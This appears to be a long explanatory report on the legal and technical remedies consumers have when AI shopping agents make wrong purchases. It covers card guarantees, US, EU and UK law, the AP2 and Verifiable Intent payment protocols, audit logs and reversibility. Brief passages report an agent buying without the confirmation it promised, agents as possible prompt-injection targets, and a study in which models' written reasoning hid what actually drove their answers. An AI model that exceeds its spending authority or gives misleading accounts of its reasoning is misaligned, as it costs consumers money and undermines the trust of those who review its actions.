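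American Express may reject claims when the request was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* illustrates the protection with a customer who asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and gets one beside a busy street. That claim might well fail, because people disagree about what counts as quiet. A claim over a room that cost $280 would be much easier to make. Someone who asks only for "a blender" probably has no protection.

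The value of the guarantee also depends on what the record of intent contains. If it contains the original instruction, "refundable, under $400", a non-refundable room is clearly an error. But ChatGPT Wallet asks the user to approve each purchase just before payment. If American Express treats that approval as the intent, an agent that buys exactly what the user approved has made no error, even if it ignored the original instruction. The guarantee would then cover little more than purchases that differ from what the user approved.

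This problem would be smaller for agents that buy without asking each time, because the original instruction might be the only record. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI hopes to move toward such agents.

Visa has not made a similar promise. The American Bazaar, a news site, reports that Visa's Jack Forestell expects to handle agent disputes under the usual rules, which depend on whether the consumer intended the purchase and the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged that both might have done their part and yet "something happened in the middle". Visa's answer is to collect more data to prevent such problems, which is useful but doesn't compensate consumers when they still occur.

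PayPal lets people check out inside AI chats such as Perplexity. Its standard buyer protection covers purchases that never arrive or that differ significantly from the seller's description. As with most card disputes, it helps buyers when the seller is at fault but not when an agent orders the wrong product.

### One complaint, from the provider and back again

Suppose a ChatGPT Wallet user asks for a refundable hotel room under $400, and the agent finds a non-refundable one for $390. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a guide on a Korean developer forum, lists what the approval screen shows: the merchant, the items, the total, the card, the delivery details and any terms for repeat payments. The list doesn't include cancellation terms. The user sees a suitable hotel within budget and approves the purchase with Face ID. When the trip falls through a week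 later, they learn that they can't get a refund.

The complaint would probably go like this:

1. The user contacts OpenAI. Under the Wallet terms, as Chargeflow summarizes them, OpenAI is not the seller and doesn't decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it. It may share its record of the purchase. It refers the user to the hotel.
2. The hotel replies that it described the room accurately. It may also have trouble finding the payment, because the Wallet pays with a substitute card number and the receipt can show four final digits that the user doesn't recognize.
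3. The user disputes the charge with the card issuer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises that users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes. But those protections mostly concern thieves and sellers at fault, and the charge matches what the user approved. The issuer rejects the claim.
4. The user returns to OpenAI and sends a formal notice of dispute through its online form. The two sides have 60 days to settle, and either can ask for a settlement conference. After that, the user can start arbitration.

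The approval record weakens the user's case at the second and third stages, because it shows that they agreed to this room at this price. The earlier chat message containing the word "refundable" is their best evidence, but it helps mainly against OpenAI. A line about cancellation on the approval screen would probably have prevented the dispute.

The user would have a better case if the details had changed after approval. The Wallet is supposed to request approval again when something important changes, so a $620 charge after the user approved a $390 room would breach OpenAI's rules. The issuer would also have a reason to doubt that the user authorized the payment.

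It is safer for consumers to write to their card issuer immediately than to wait for OpenAI's answer. OpenAI's terms pause the legal time limits for claims between the company and the user during the 60 days of talks, but they can't pause the issuer's deadline for billing disputes. Kiplinger also advises consumers to revoke the agent's access and take screenshots of every transaction.

### Breach of contract

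A contract claim is strongest when the provider has made a specific promise, such as to ask for approval before each payment. A claim over a misread instruction is harder to win. OpenAI, for example, tells users that output may be wrong and that they must check it. Its terms also replace any earlier agreement, so a user can't easily rely on an advertisement. US courts sometimes refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, but too rarely for a consumer to count on it.

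If a court treated the provider as the consumer's legal agent, the provider would owe compensation for ignoring instructions and might have to hand over any secret commission from the hotel. OpenAI says users are responsible for their agents' actions, which suggests the company doesn't accept this role.

A consumer who wins a contract claim should receive enough money to put them where they would have been if the agent had followed instructions. Suppose a suitable refundable room would have cost $390. If the consumer stays in the $620 room, they have lost $230, less any extra value they got from the better room. If the trip is cancelled, they have lost the full $620, because they would have cancelled the refundable room and paid nothing. They must take reasonable steps to reduce the loss, for example by asking the hotel to move the booking.

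Consumers in the EU have stronger rights against the provider. Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, a digital service must match its contract and have the qualities consumers can reasonably expect from services of that type. This applies even if the consumer provides personal data instead of money, as long as the provider uses the data for its own purposes. The provider can lower the standard only if the consumer expressly and separately accepts a particular shortcoming, so a general warning that AI makes mistakes is not enough.

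However, the directive's own remedies concern the agent, not the hotel room. The provider may have to fix the service, reduce its price or let the consumer end the contract. Each country's law of damages determines whether the provider must also pay the €620.

In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to perform services with reasonable care and skill. A provider can't exclude that duty or cap its liability below the price of the service, and any higher cap must still be fair. But the consumer has to show a lack of care, and one mistake by a usually reliable agent may not prove it. Evidence that the provider knew its agent often ignored cancellation terms would be much more persuasive.

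### Negligence and product liability

A consumer might instead argue that the provider was negligent in building or testing the agent. In the United States, the economic loss rule usually blocks this claim. Under this rule, someone who suffers only a financial loss, with no injury or property damage, generally can't recover it for negligence. When the two sides have a contract, courts expect them to rely on it. Otherwise, a customer could avoid the contract's limits by suing for negligence over the same failure.

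The California Supreme Court applied the rule in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022). A homeowner claimed that the bank had carelessly handled his requests to modify his loans, and that he lost his house as a result. The court held that he couldn't sue for negligence, because the claim arose from his mortgage contract and the loss was purely financial. Since the court applied this reasoning even to the loss of a house, it will probably also defeat a negligence claim over a mistaken hotel booking.

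The rule has exceptions, including one for some careless false statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after traveling. The airline then refused him the reduced fare because its policy required passengers to apply before traveling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the passenger 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

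The Air Canada case could help a consumer whose agent tells them that a room is refundable when it isn't. It is less useful when the agent silently books the wrong room, because the consumer has no false statement to rely on. Air Canada was also selling its own tickets, whereas an agent provider usually describes someone else's product and warns users not to rely on its output alone.

Product liability helps consumers because they need to prove only that a defective product caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. But it mostly covers injuries and damage to other property. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, has the same limit, though it expressly treats software as a product, so a provider can't object that an AI agent isn't a physical thing.

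The directive provides compensation for death, personal injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, purely economic loss, such as money spent on an unwanted room, should not by itself trigger liability.

The directive could still cover some agent failures. If a defective agent deletes a consumer's family photos while tidying up order confirmations, the lost photos count as damage. If it orders a blender for the wrong voltage and the blender burns the kitchen counter, the consumer could claim for the counter if they could show that a defect in the agent caused the fire. The consumer could not recover the price of an unwanted order on its own in either case.

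### The children's purchases

US law also prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company's claim can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone. OpenAI had said that its Operator agent would ask before buying, but the agent bought Geoffrey Fowler's $31 eggs without asking. A provider that keeps making such a promise after learning that its agents often act otherwise would be vulnerable under this law.

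The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can find a practice unfair even if the company made no false claim. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Between 2014 and 2017, the commission used this test against three companies that had charged parents for things their children bought inside apps. Many of the apps were free to download, and the children may not have known that game items such as virtual coins cost real money.

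| Company | How children could buy without a parent's consent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | After a parent entered a password, more purchases could follow for 15 minutes without it, and Apple did not explain this | Apple agreed in January 2014 to give full refunds, totaling at least $32.5 million |
| Google | At first no password was needed; later, a password opened an undisclosed 30-minute window | Google agreed in September 2014 to give full refunds, totaling at least $19 million |
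| Amazon | At first no password was needed; from March 2012, Amazon required one only for single charges above $20 | A court found Amazon liable in April 2016; more than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds in 2017 |

One parent told the commission that her daughter had spent $2,600 in a game called *Tap Pet Hotel*. Apple had to pay the commission the difference if its refunds fell short of $32.5 million, so it couldn't save money by making refunds hard to claim. Google accepted a similar condition.

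Joshua Wright, one of the four commissioners who voted on the Apple settlement, dissented. He argued that only a tiny share of Apple's customers had suffered unwanted charges, while many others benefited from not having to enter a password each time. In his view, the commission had not shown that the harm outweighed the convenience.

Amazon refused to settle, so the commission sued it in July 2014. Amazon argued that it had refunded customers who complained. Judge John Coughenour held that the refunds did not cure the injury, because many parents never noticed the charges and those who did had to spend time getting their money back. He also found that parents could not be expected to guard against charges in apps labeled as free.

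As a remedy, the commission asked for a lump sum of $26.5 million, but Coughenour instead ordered Amazon to contact affected customers and offer refunds. He rejected Amazon's proposal to issue the refunds as gift cards. The refunds covered charges from November 2011 to May 2016. Both sides dropped their appeals in April 2017.

### Does the same principle apply to AI agents?

The settlements required Apple and Google to get the account holder's "express, informed consent" before billing for an in-app purchase. For a single charge, the companies had to state clearly what the purchase was, how much it cost and which account they would bill, and the account holder then had to deliberately approve it. The companies could also get consent to future charges in advance, but they had to explain what the consent covered and how to withdraw it.

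Both options apply easily to AI agents. Approving a purchase on ChatGPT Wallet's screen resembles consenting to a single charge. An agent that buys without asking each time needs something closer to advance consent, with a stated spending limit, a duration and an off switch. A consumer who allows bookings up to $400 has not consented to a $620 booking, so a provider that lets its agent make one has arguably caused the same injury as Apple did.

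A provider might be liable even if the hotel bills the consumer whose agent booked the room, whereas Apple billed parents itself and kept a share of each payment. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company liable for unfair practices because its website let people create and send checks without proper verification, even though fraudsters wrote the bad checks.

The condition about avoiding injury is harder to meet. Many parents did not know that a free game could charge them, but someone who sends an agent shopping knows that it can spend money and may have ignored warnings to check its work. If the agent offers to confirm each purchase and the user turns that off, the provider can argue that the user could easily have avoided the loss. That argument is less convincing if the provider makes confirmation tedious or keeps important facts, such as cancellation terms, off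 the screen.

The cases against the app stores also concerned a design that worked as intended, since Apple had chosen the 15-minute window. No provider intends its agent to overlook the word "refundable". An occasional error in a carefully tested agent is probably not an unfair practice, especially if most users benefit from the service, and Wright's objection would be stronger here than it was against Apple. But a provider has made a design choice if it knows its agent regularly exceeds spending limits and does not add a simple check that would block those payments.

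The principle therefore seems most useful when an agent buys without permission or exceeds a clear limit. It helps less when the user approved a poor choice or the agent misinterpreted a vague request.

It has also been harder for the Federal Trade Commission to win refunds for consumers since 2021, when the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the commission had long used to seek money in federal court authorizes only injunctions. The commission can still negotiate refunds, as it did with Apple and Google, or seek them through slower procedures. It also has stronger powers under some laws. In September 2025, for example, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, over claims that it had enrolled people in Prime subscriptions without their consent. No such law covers one-time purchases by AI agents in general.

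Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, but most US states have similar laws that let individuals sue and often make a losing company pay the consumer's legal fees. These state laws are probably the best legal basis for a US claim against a provider, as long as the consumer can identify a misleading promise or an unfair design, not just a bad purchase. In the UK, consumers can sometimes claim damages for misleading practices.

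### Why small losses rarely reach court

Suing makes financial sense only if

*p* · *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of winning, *L* is the amount at stake and *c* is the cost of bringing the claim, including the consumer's time. With a 30% chance of success, the hotel claim is worth $186 and the claim for the two blenders is worth $54. A lawyer would charge more than either for an hour's work. As the federal judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004, "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30".

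Few customers claim refunds even when claiming is free. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told employees in January 2014 that the company had already emailed 28 million customers about children's purchases and received 37,000 claims, or about one for every 757 emails. Many recipients probably had nothing to claim, but others may have ignored the message or forgotten the charge.

Courts traditionally handle small losses through class actions, in which one case covers everyone affected. OpenAI's terms rule out class actions and send most disputes to individual arbitration, where a private arbitrator makes a binding decision. Under *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a case about $30.22 in sales tax, US courts generally enforce such terms. OpenAI's users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account, but they would have to read the terms before anything goes wrong.

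Arbitration gives a consumer some chance of redress, though one user's win does little to help others. OpenAI's arbitration hearings normally take place by video, and the company won't seek its legal costs unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous.

Small-claims court is often a better choice. OpenAI's terms allow individual claims there without going through the 60 days of talks or arbitration. In California, it costs $30 to file a claim of up to $1,500, and the parties normally appear without lawyers. The company has to send someone to defend a $620 claim, and may decide that a refund is cheaper. However, another clause in OpenAI's terms requires court cases to be filed in San Francisco, so the company might object to a claim filed in another state, such as Ohio.

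Consumers in the EU and the UK can usually sue in their own country's courts if the provider directed its business there. In the UK, a term that forces a consumer into arbitration over a claim of £5,000 or less is automatically unfair, so it isn't binding.

Lawyers have also used arbitration clauses against the companies that wrote them, by filing individual claims for thousands of customers at once. The company owes fees on each claim in these mass arbitrations. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 claims over recordings by its Alexa devices.

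OpenAI's terms make mass arbitration less effective. If the same or similar lawyers bring at least 25 substantially similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company groups them into batches of up to 50, with one set of fees for each batch. A thousand claimants would generate 20 sets of fees instead of 1,000. The rule might not apply to agent mistakes if the arbitration company decides that claims over a wrong blender and a non-refundable room are too different to group, but those differences would also make the claims harder for lawyers to prepare in bulk. Mass arbitration would work best against a single fault that affected many people in the same way, such as an update that made an agent submit every order twice.

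In the UK, the Financial Ombudsman Service can resolve consumers' complaints against banks and card issuers for free. It can't normally hear a complaint against an AI company unless the complaint concerns a financial service that the company is authorized to provide, such as starting payments from a bank account. A consumer might therefore get a free decision about the bank's part in a mistake but have to go to court over the AI company's part.

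Public authorities and consumer groups can pursue a company when individuals don't find it worthwhile. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and order it to compensate customers. In the EU, approved consumer organizations can seek compensation for groups of consumers when a company breaks certain EU laws, including the Digital Content Directive. US state attorneys general can often seek refunds under their own consumer protection laws.

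State attorneys general and consumer groups need to see a pattern before they act, but a consumer who gets no help from OpenAI, the hotel or the bank may never tell them. Filing a complaint takes a few minutes. It probably won't recover that person's $620, but enough similar complaints could show that an agent's mistakes come from a fault its provider should have fixed.

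## Records that show what was asked and what was done

A consumer who asked for a refundable room under $400 and got a non-refundable one for $620 has to prove what they asked for. The bank's records show a $620 payment, the hotel's show an order for a non-refundable room, and often only the agent provider has the instruction. New payment protocols would put part of that instruction into a signed record that nobody can secretly alter. Such a record makes it easy to prove that the agent exceeded a price limit, but it is less help in proving that the agent ignored a condition such as "refundable". It can also defeat a consumer's claim as easily as support it.

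### The problem of proof

Panelists at The Clearing House's annual conference in November 2026 discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated to software, PYMNTS reports. The Clearing House is a bank-owned company that runs several US payment systems. A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Applying that rule would require proof of what the instructions were.

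According to American Banker, banks' existing checks don't help much because banks built them for human customers. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, says in *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* that companies have no consistent way to verify a user's intent or an agent's identity.

The consumer may still have the chat in which they gave the instruction. But a screenshot of it is easy to fake, so a hotel or a bank has some reason to doubt it. A consumer who deletes old chats may delete their only record of asking for a refundable booking.

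### How Google's protocol records permission

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. More than 60 companies supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The original design had separate mandates for the consumer's intent, the cart and the payment. The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two:

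- The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy. It goes to the seller.
- The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. It goes to the company that supplies the payment credential, such as a digital wallet, and to the seller's payment processor. The card network may receive it too.

Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate approves one particular purchase.

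If the consumer is present, a hotel booking works like this:

1. The agent chooses a room. The hotel sends back a signed checkout, which lists the room and the price.
2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate.
3. A "trusted surface" shows both to the consumer. This is a screen that runs ordinary software with no AI model involved, so the agent can't change what it displays. The consumer approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
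4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and supplies a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the hotel. The hotel checks that the mandate matches its own checkout, and its payment processor checks the payment.
6. The hotel and the processor each return a signed receipt.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats the agent as a possible attacker. It assumes nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so ordinary software has to do all the checking.

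A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key. The signing software reduces the mandate *m* to a number of fixed length, called a hash or H(*m*), and calculates a signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits H(*m*). If someone later changes a limit of $400 to $620, the hash changes and the check fails. The protocol's default hash has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, so nobody could realistically find a different text with the same hash.

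Both closed mandates also contain the hash of the hotel's signed checkout, so an agent can't attach the consumer's approval of a $390 room to a $620 one.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed this exact text, so it matters whose key it was. AP2 allows either the consumer to sign with a credential from an outside issuer or the agent provider to sign after asking the consumer. If the provider signs, everyone else has to trust that it asked. Its signature might satisfy a hotel, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute between the consumer and the provider. The sample mandates in AP2's documentation use a provider's key.

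### When the consumer is absent

If the consumer won't be there for the purchase, they approve open mandates in advance. The agent has to repeat back what it thinks the consumer wants, and the consumer confirms it on the trusted surface. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so no other software can use them. When the agent finds a room, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones. The companies that receive them check that the purchase meets the consumer's conditions.

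A seller that isn't sure it can meet those conditions can require the consumer to come back and confirm. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandates last an hour. An hour would be too short for an agent that waits weeks for a price to fall.

A simplified pair of open mandates for an invented hotel might read as follows:

```
CHECKOUT MANDATE
Allowed seller:      Harbor Hotel
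Acceptable item:     DBL-FLEX, "Double room, free cancellation"
Quantity:            1

PAYMENT MANDATE
Allowed payee:       Harbor Hotel
Maximum amount:      40000 (US cents)
Allowed card:        ending in 1234
Linked to:           hash of the checkout mandate

IN BOTH
Agent's public key:  7MAQ...
Expires:             one hour after signing
Signed with:         the consumer's key
```

The table shows what should happen if the agent makes a mistake.

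| What the agent does | Result of the checks |
|---|---|
| Books the refundable room at $620 | The wallet refuses to pay, because the price exceeds the maximum |
| Books a non-refundable room at $390 | The hotel refuses the order, because the item code is not on the list |
| Orders two refundable rooms together | The hotel refuses the order, because the quantity is wrong |
| Submits the same order twice | The wallet, network or processor may refuse the second payment |
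| Leaves out "refundable" when it drafts the mandate | Every check passes |

The protocol can therefore prevent some mistakes as well as record them. If the wallet paid $620 anyway, the mandate would show that the agent had exceeded the limit and that the wallet had failed to check it.

The non-refundable room at $390 is harder to catch than the table suggests, because the hotel must give refundable rooms their own item code and the agent must know that code before the consumer signs. Version 0.2 defines only two conditions for checkout mandates, a list of allowed sellers and a list of acceptable items, so a consumer can't use them to ask for any refundable room in Lisbon. Developers can add new conditions, but sellers would also have to state their cancellation terms in a form that software can test. AP2's sample checkout gives the return policy only as "30-day returns".

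The documentation is also unclear about units. It defines the maximum amount in cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If two companies read 40000 differently, one would enforce a limit of $400 and the other $40,000.

The last row of the table shows the most serious problem. The protocol's stated principle is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", but the agent still infers the consumer's intent when it drafts the mandate. If it misreads the request, the consumer's only protection is to notice the omission on the approval screen. A consumer who doesn't notice ends up with signed proof that they would accept any double room for up to $400.

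The $400 maximum is in the payment mandate, which a hotel normally doesn't see unless it processes its own payments. Keeping the limit from the hotel helps the consumer bargain, since a seller that knows a buyer's limit can charge up to it. But under several of the contract rules on mistake, the consumer has a better case if the hotel had reason to know of the limit.

### Mastercard's and Visa's versions

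Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google, and it works alongside AP2. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 standardizes how companies define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardizes how they prove it, without relying on one company's private logs. It has three layers, which *Legal Context Protocol* summarizes:

- The card issuer signs a record that ties the consumer to the card. It lasts about a year.
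- The consumer signs the conditions, such as an amount, a type of seller, a period or a region. This layer lasts about 15 minutes if the consumer is buying immediately, and from 24 hours to 30 days if the agent will buy alone.
- An agent that buys alone signs a record of what it did. This layer lasts about five minutes.

The lifetimes limit when the agent can use each layer to pay. Companies can still keep an expired record as evidence.

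Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* is a draft specification, version 0.1. Its conditions cover details of the transaction, such as the item, the buyer and the price. A proposal submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, would add conditions about outside circumstances, such as whether a venue is open when the agent pays.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, is meant to help online stores tell customers' agents from the malicious bots they try to block. The agent signs its messages to the store, and the store uses a public key to check which agent sent them, when, and whether it is browsing or paying. The signatures help to prove that a known agent placed an order, but not that the order was what the consumer wanted.

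| | AP2 | Verifiable Intent | Trusted Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Set and check the agent's permission | Prove what the consumer approved and the agent did | Identify a genuine agent to the store |
| Who signs | Seller, consumer or provider, and the agent if it buys alone | Card issuer, consumer, and the agent if it buys alone | Agent |
| Does it record the $400 limit? | Yes | Yes | No |
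| Does it record "refundable"? | Only through an item code or an added condition | Probably only in the same way | No |

Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance on April 28, 2026. Google called its contribution "transitioning ownership", according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Neither is a finished FIDO standard. FIDO Alliance (2026) describes them as a starting point for a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. Visa's protocol was not among the initial contributions, though Visa and Mastercard are also working with Ant International on a shared protocol for identifying agents, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026).

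For now, these records probably don't exist for most agent purchases, because agents mostly order through stores' ordinary web pages. A store that receives only a completed web form has no checkout mandate to verify, and a bank gets no payment mandate when an agent signs in with the customer's password.

### What an audit log needs

Mandates record the permission and the final order, but not what happened in between. If the hotel's page wrongly listed free cancellation, for example, the consumer needs a copy of that page. An audit log could supply one if it included the pages the agent viewed.

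| What to record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The consumer's exact words, including later changes | Whether the agent misread the request |
| The pages, prices and terms the agent received, including text invisible to people | Whether the seller misdescribed the room or someone planted false instructions |
| Each order and payment the agent submitted, and the replies | Whether the agent ordered twice or the store charged twice |
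| What each approval screen showed and what the consumer chose | What the consumer actually agreed to |
| The version of the agent, its AI model and its settings | Whether other customers had the same fault |
| The time of each step, with the time zone | Whether the consumer cancelled, or withdrew the agent's access, in time |
| Proof against tampering | Whether anyone changed the log afterwards |

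The time at which a customer withdrew access has become more important since Wells Fargo began to demand evidence of it.

Providers can protect a log against tampering by linking its entries. If *e<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th entry, the software calculates

*h<sub>i</sub>* = H(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *e<sub>i</sub>*),

so that each hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it. Changing the third entry of a 40-entry log would change every hash from the third onward.

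The provider could still alter an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. To rule that out, it has to give the final hash to someone else at the time of purchase, for example by printing it on the consumer's receipt. Even then, the hashes can't prove that the log is complete, because the software might never have recorded an important step.

### Who should keep the log, and for how long

The agent provider has to create the log, because no other company sees every step. The provider shouldn't have the only copy, since the consumer's complaint may be against it. The simplest solution is to send the consumer a copy automatically after each purchase. An independent archive would be harder to tamper with, but it would cost more and give another company a detailed record of what people buy.

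In a dispute over an AP2 transaction, the agent or the seller may be able to provide the checkout mandate, while the agent, wallet, network or payment processor may be able to provide the payment mandate. Someone has to combine the two to get a complete record. The AP2 specification says automatic retrieval would be very useful, but it doesn't cover retrieval, retention or how to use the records in a dispute.

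How long to keep records depends on how long the consumer has to complain. Visa's 120-day minimum for order confirmations is too short for trips booked far ahead, and shorter than the 13 months EU and UK customers have to report an unauthorized payment. It would be reasonable for the provider to keep the instruction, mandates, final order and receipts for 13 months after the payment or the stay, whichever is later. Copies of every page the agent visited are more intrusive, so the provider could delete them about six months after delivery or the stay. Any complaint should stop deletion until the dispute is over.

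The consumer should be able to read the whole log at any time. The bank and the seller need only the parts that bear on a dispute. AP2 and Verifiable Intent support this through selective disclosure, which lets an agent reveal some details of a signed record and hide the rest. Mastercard says this lets companies verify details for a dispute without exposing sensitive information more widely. The provider's staff should have access only for complaints, security and repairs. If the provider could also use the logs for advertising, it would have a reason to collect more than a dispute requires.

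### What a good record still can't prove

A signed mandate proves that the consumer gave permission, but not that they understood what they approved, since people can approve a screen with a fingerprint without reading it. The record is most persuasive if it includes the screen the consumer saw, because an arbitrator can then check whether "non-refundable" appeared and how prominently.

A record can't clarify a vague instruction. If a consumer asked for "a blender" and got a tiny one, the log will show that request and that purchase. It might also show that the agent never asked a follow-up question, but not whether it should have.

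The agent's explanation is also unreliable. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave AI models hints that changed their answers, then checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them about 25% of the time. Models have improved since, but an agent that writes "I chose this room because it was closest to the station" may still have chosen it because it was in the top row. A log should therefore be based on the pages the agent received and the actions it took, with its stated reasons treated as a clue at most.

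Detailed logs also expose customers' private lives. A year of purchases can reveal a pregnancy, an illness, a religion or an affair, and the conversations about those purchases can reveal more. According to PYMNTS, the Clearing House panel also heard that an agent sent to buy something might see account information it doesn't need for the job. A log that copied every page would then contain the customer's salary and rent, even if the task was only to buy a blender. Selective disclosure limits what the hotel and the bank see, but it doesn't protect a full log from a thief who breaks into the provider's systems.

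### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep logs, but this probably doesn't cover shopping agents. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and providers and business users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk categories include systems that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, but not systems that buy household goods or book hotels. The logs are mainly for monitoring risks, and the logging rules don't give consumers a right to a copy.

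Data-access law is more useful. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart, people can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, which should include their instructions and a record of their purchases. The copy is normally free, and the company has one month to reply, or up to three for complex requests. In *FT v DW* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a patient could get a first copy of his medical records free even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist. A consumer seeking evidence against an agent provider could rely on the same reasoning.

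These rights have limits. A company can withhold some material to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy, and it can't provide a log it never made. Data protection law also requires companies to delete data they no longer need. A consumer who needs the data for a legal claim can ask the company to keep it, but must do so before it is deleted. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Depending on the final wording, a provider might use that exception to refuse a consumer who wants a log only to recover €620.

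The United States has no general federal right of this kind. California residents can ask larger businesses for the specific personal information those businesses hold about them, and the business normally has 45 days to answer. Several other states have similar laws. If a bank rejects a claim over an electronic transfer, the customer can ask for the documents the bank relied on. Credit card customers have a comparable right to documentary evidence of the debt. But these banking rights cover only the bank's file, which may not contain the customer's instruction to the agent.

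### Whether records would help consumers or defeat their claims

Without access rights, records would probably help companies more than consumers, because companies hold the records and can choose when to produce them. A hotel has good reason to send the bank a mandate showing that the consumer approved the room, and some sellers already have tools that supply such evidence for card disputes. A provider has less reason to volunteer a log showing that its agent overlooked the word "refundable". Goodwin advises companies to preserve records and transaction details, but also warns that following the card networks' rules doesn't prevent customers from suing a platform for exceeding the authority they gave it. The same log could therefore be used for or against a provider, depending on the dispute.

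Claims from customers who change their minds and blame the agent ought to fail. Reliable records would protect sellers from these claims, and sellers that feel protected may be more willing to accept orders from agents.

Records help the consumer most when the instruction was clear and the agent plainly broke it. If the consumer signed a $400 limit and the agent spent $620, the records are strong evidence against the provider and could also support a claim under American Express's guarantee. But if the consumer approved a summary that left out a condition, only the original instruction shows the mistake. A mandate therefore shouldn't count as the complete record of what the consumer asked for, and whoever decides the dispute should also see the consumer's original words.

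Giving consumers equal access to the records would correct much of the imbalance. At the time of purchase, the consumer should receive the instruction, the mandates and the final order in a form they can read and a bank can verify. If a company uses part of the log against a consumer, the consumer should be able to see the rest.

Providers also need an incentive to keep logs that could be used against them. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that its product was defective. The directive doesn't cover money wasted on an unwanted hotel room, but legislators could adopt a similar rule for agent purchases. If a provider couldn't produce a record of the consumer's instruction, a court or arbitrator would accept the consumer's account unless other evidence contradicted it. Some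 consumers might then lie about what they had asked for, but providers could protect themselves cheaply by keeping the logs.

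## Making agent purchases reversible

A purchase is reversible if the consumer can undo it within a known time and at a known cost. A buyer has a legal right to return two unwanted blenders to an EU store for the price of postage, but the $620 hotel room is non-refundable. Consumers who can cancel don't need to prove what they asked the agent to do, so reversibility avoids most of the disputes that agent mistakes cause. However, refundable rooms cost more, and people stop reading approval screens when they see too many. An agent should therefore ask for approval before a purchase only when a mistake would be expensive and hard to undo.

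### Payment, contract and consequences

A consumer can get the money back without ending the contract. If the card issuer reverses a $620 hotel payment but the booking was valid, the hotel can still demand the money, perhaps through a debt collector. Conversely, a hotel may agree to cancel a booking and then take weeks to pay the refund.

A consumer can be worse off even after a full refund. Suppose the agent books a $390 room for the wrong weekend, and the hotel cancels and refunds it a week later. By then, a room for the right weekend costs $500. The mistake has cost the consumer $110, which a refund of the original price doesn't cover.

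*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes, from R0 to R4. R1 is for actions the user can reverse exactly. There must be a full record of how things stood before, the user must be able to restore them without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Hardly any purchase could meet these conditions, since the seller sees every order and usually has to agree to the refund. A returnable blender fits better in R2, where undoing the action leaves a limited difference that the user accepts, such as the cost of postage. Waghmare and Sufi add that a refund does not prove that the other consequences are limited.

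### Asking before paying

Confirmation is the most common safeguard in current agents. Meta's Muse and ChatGPT Wallet ask the user to approve each purchase. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser that ChatGPT operates is also designed to ask before actions that could be hard to reverse, such as confirming a booking. A user who has allowed ChatGPT onto a website still has to approve the payment there.

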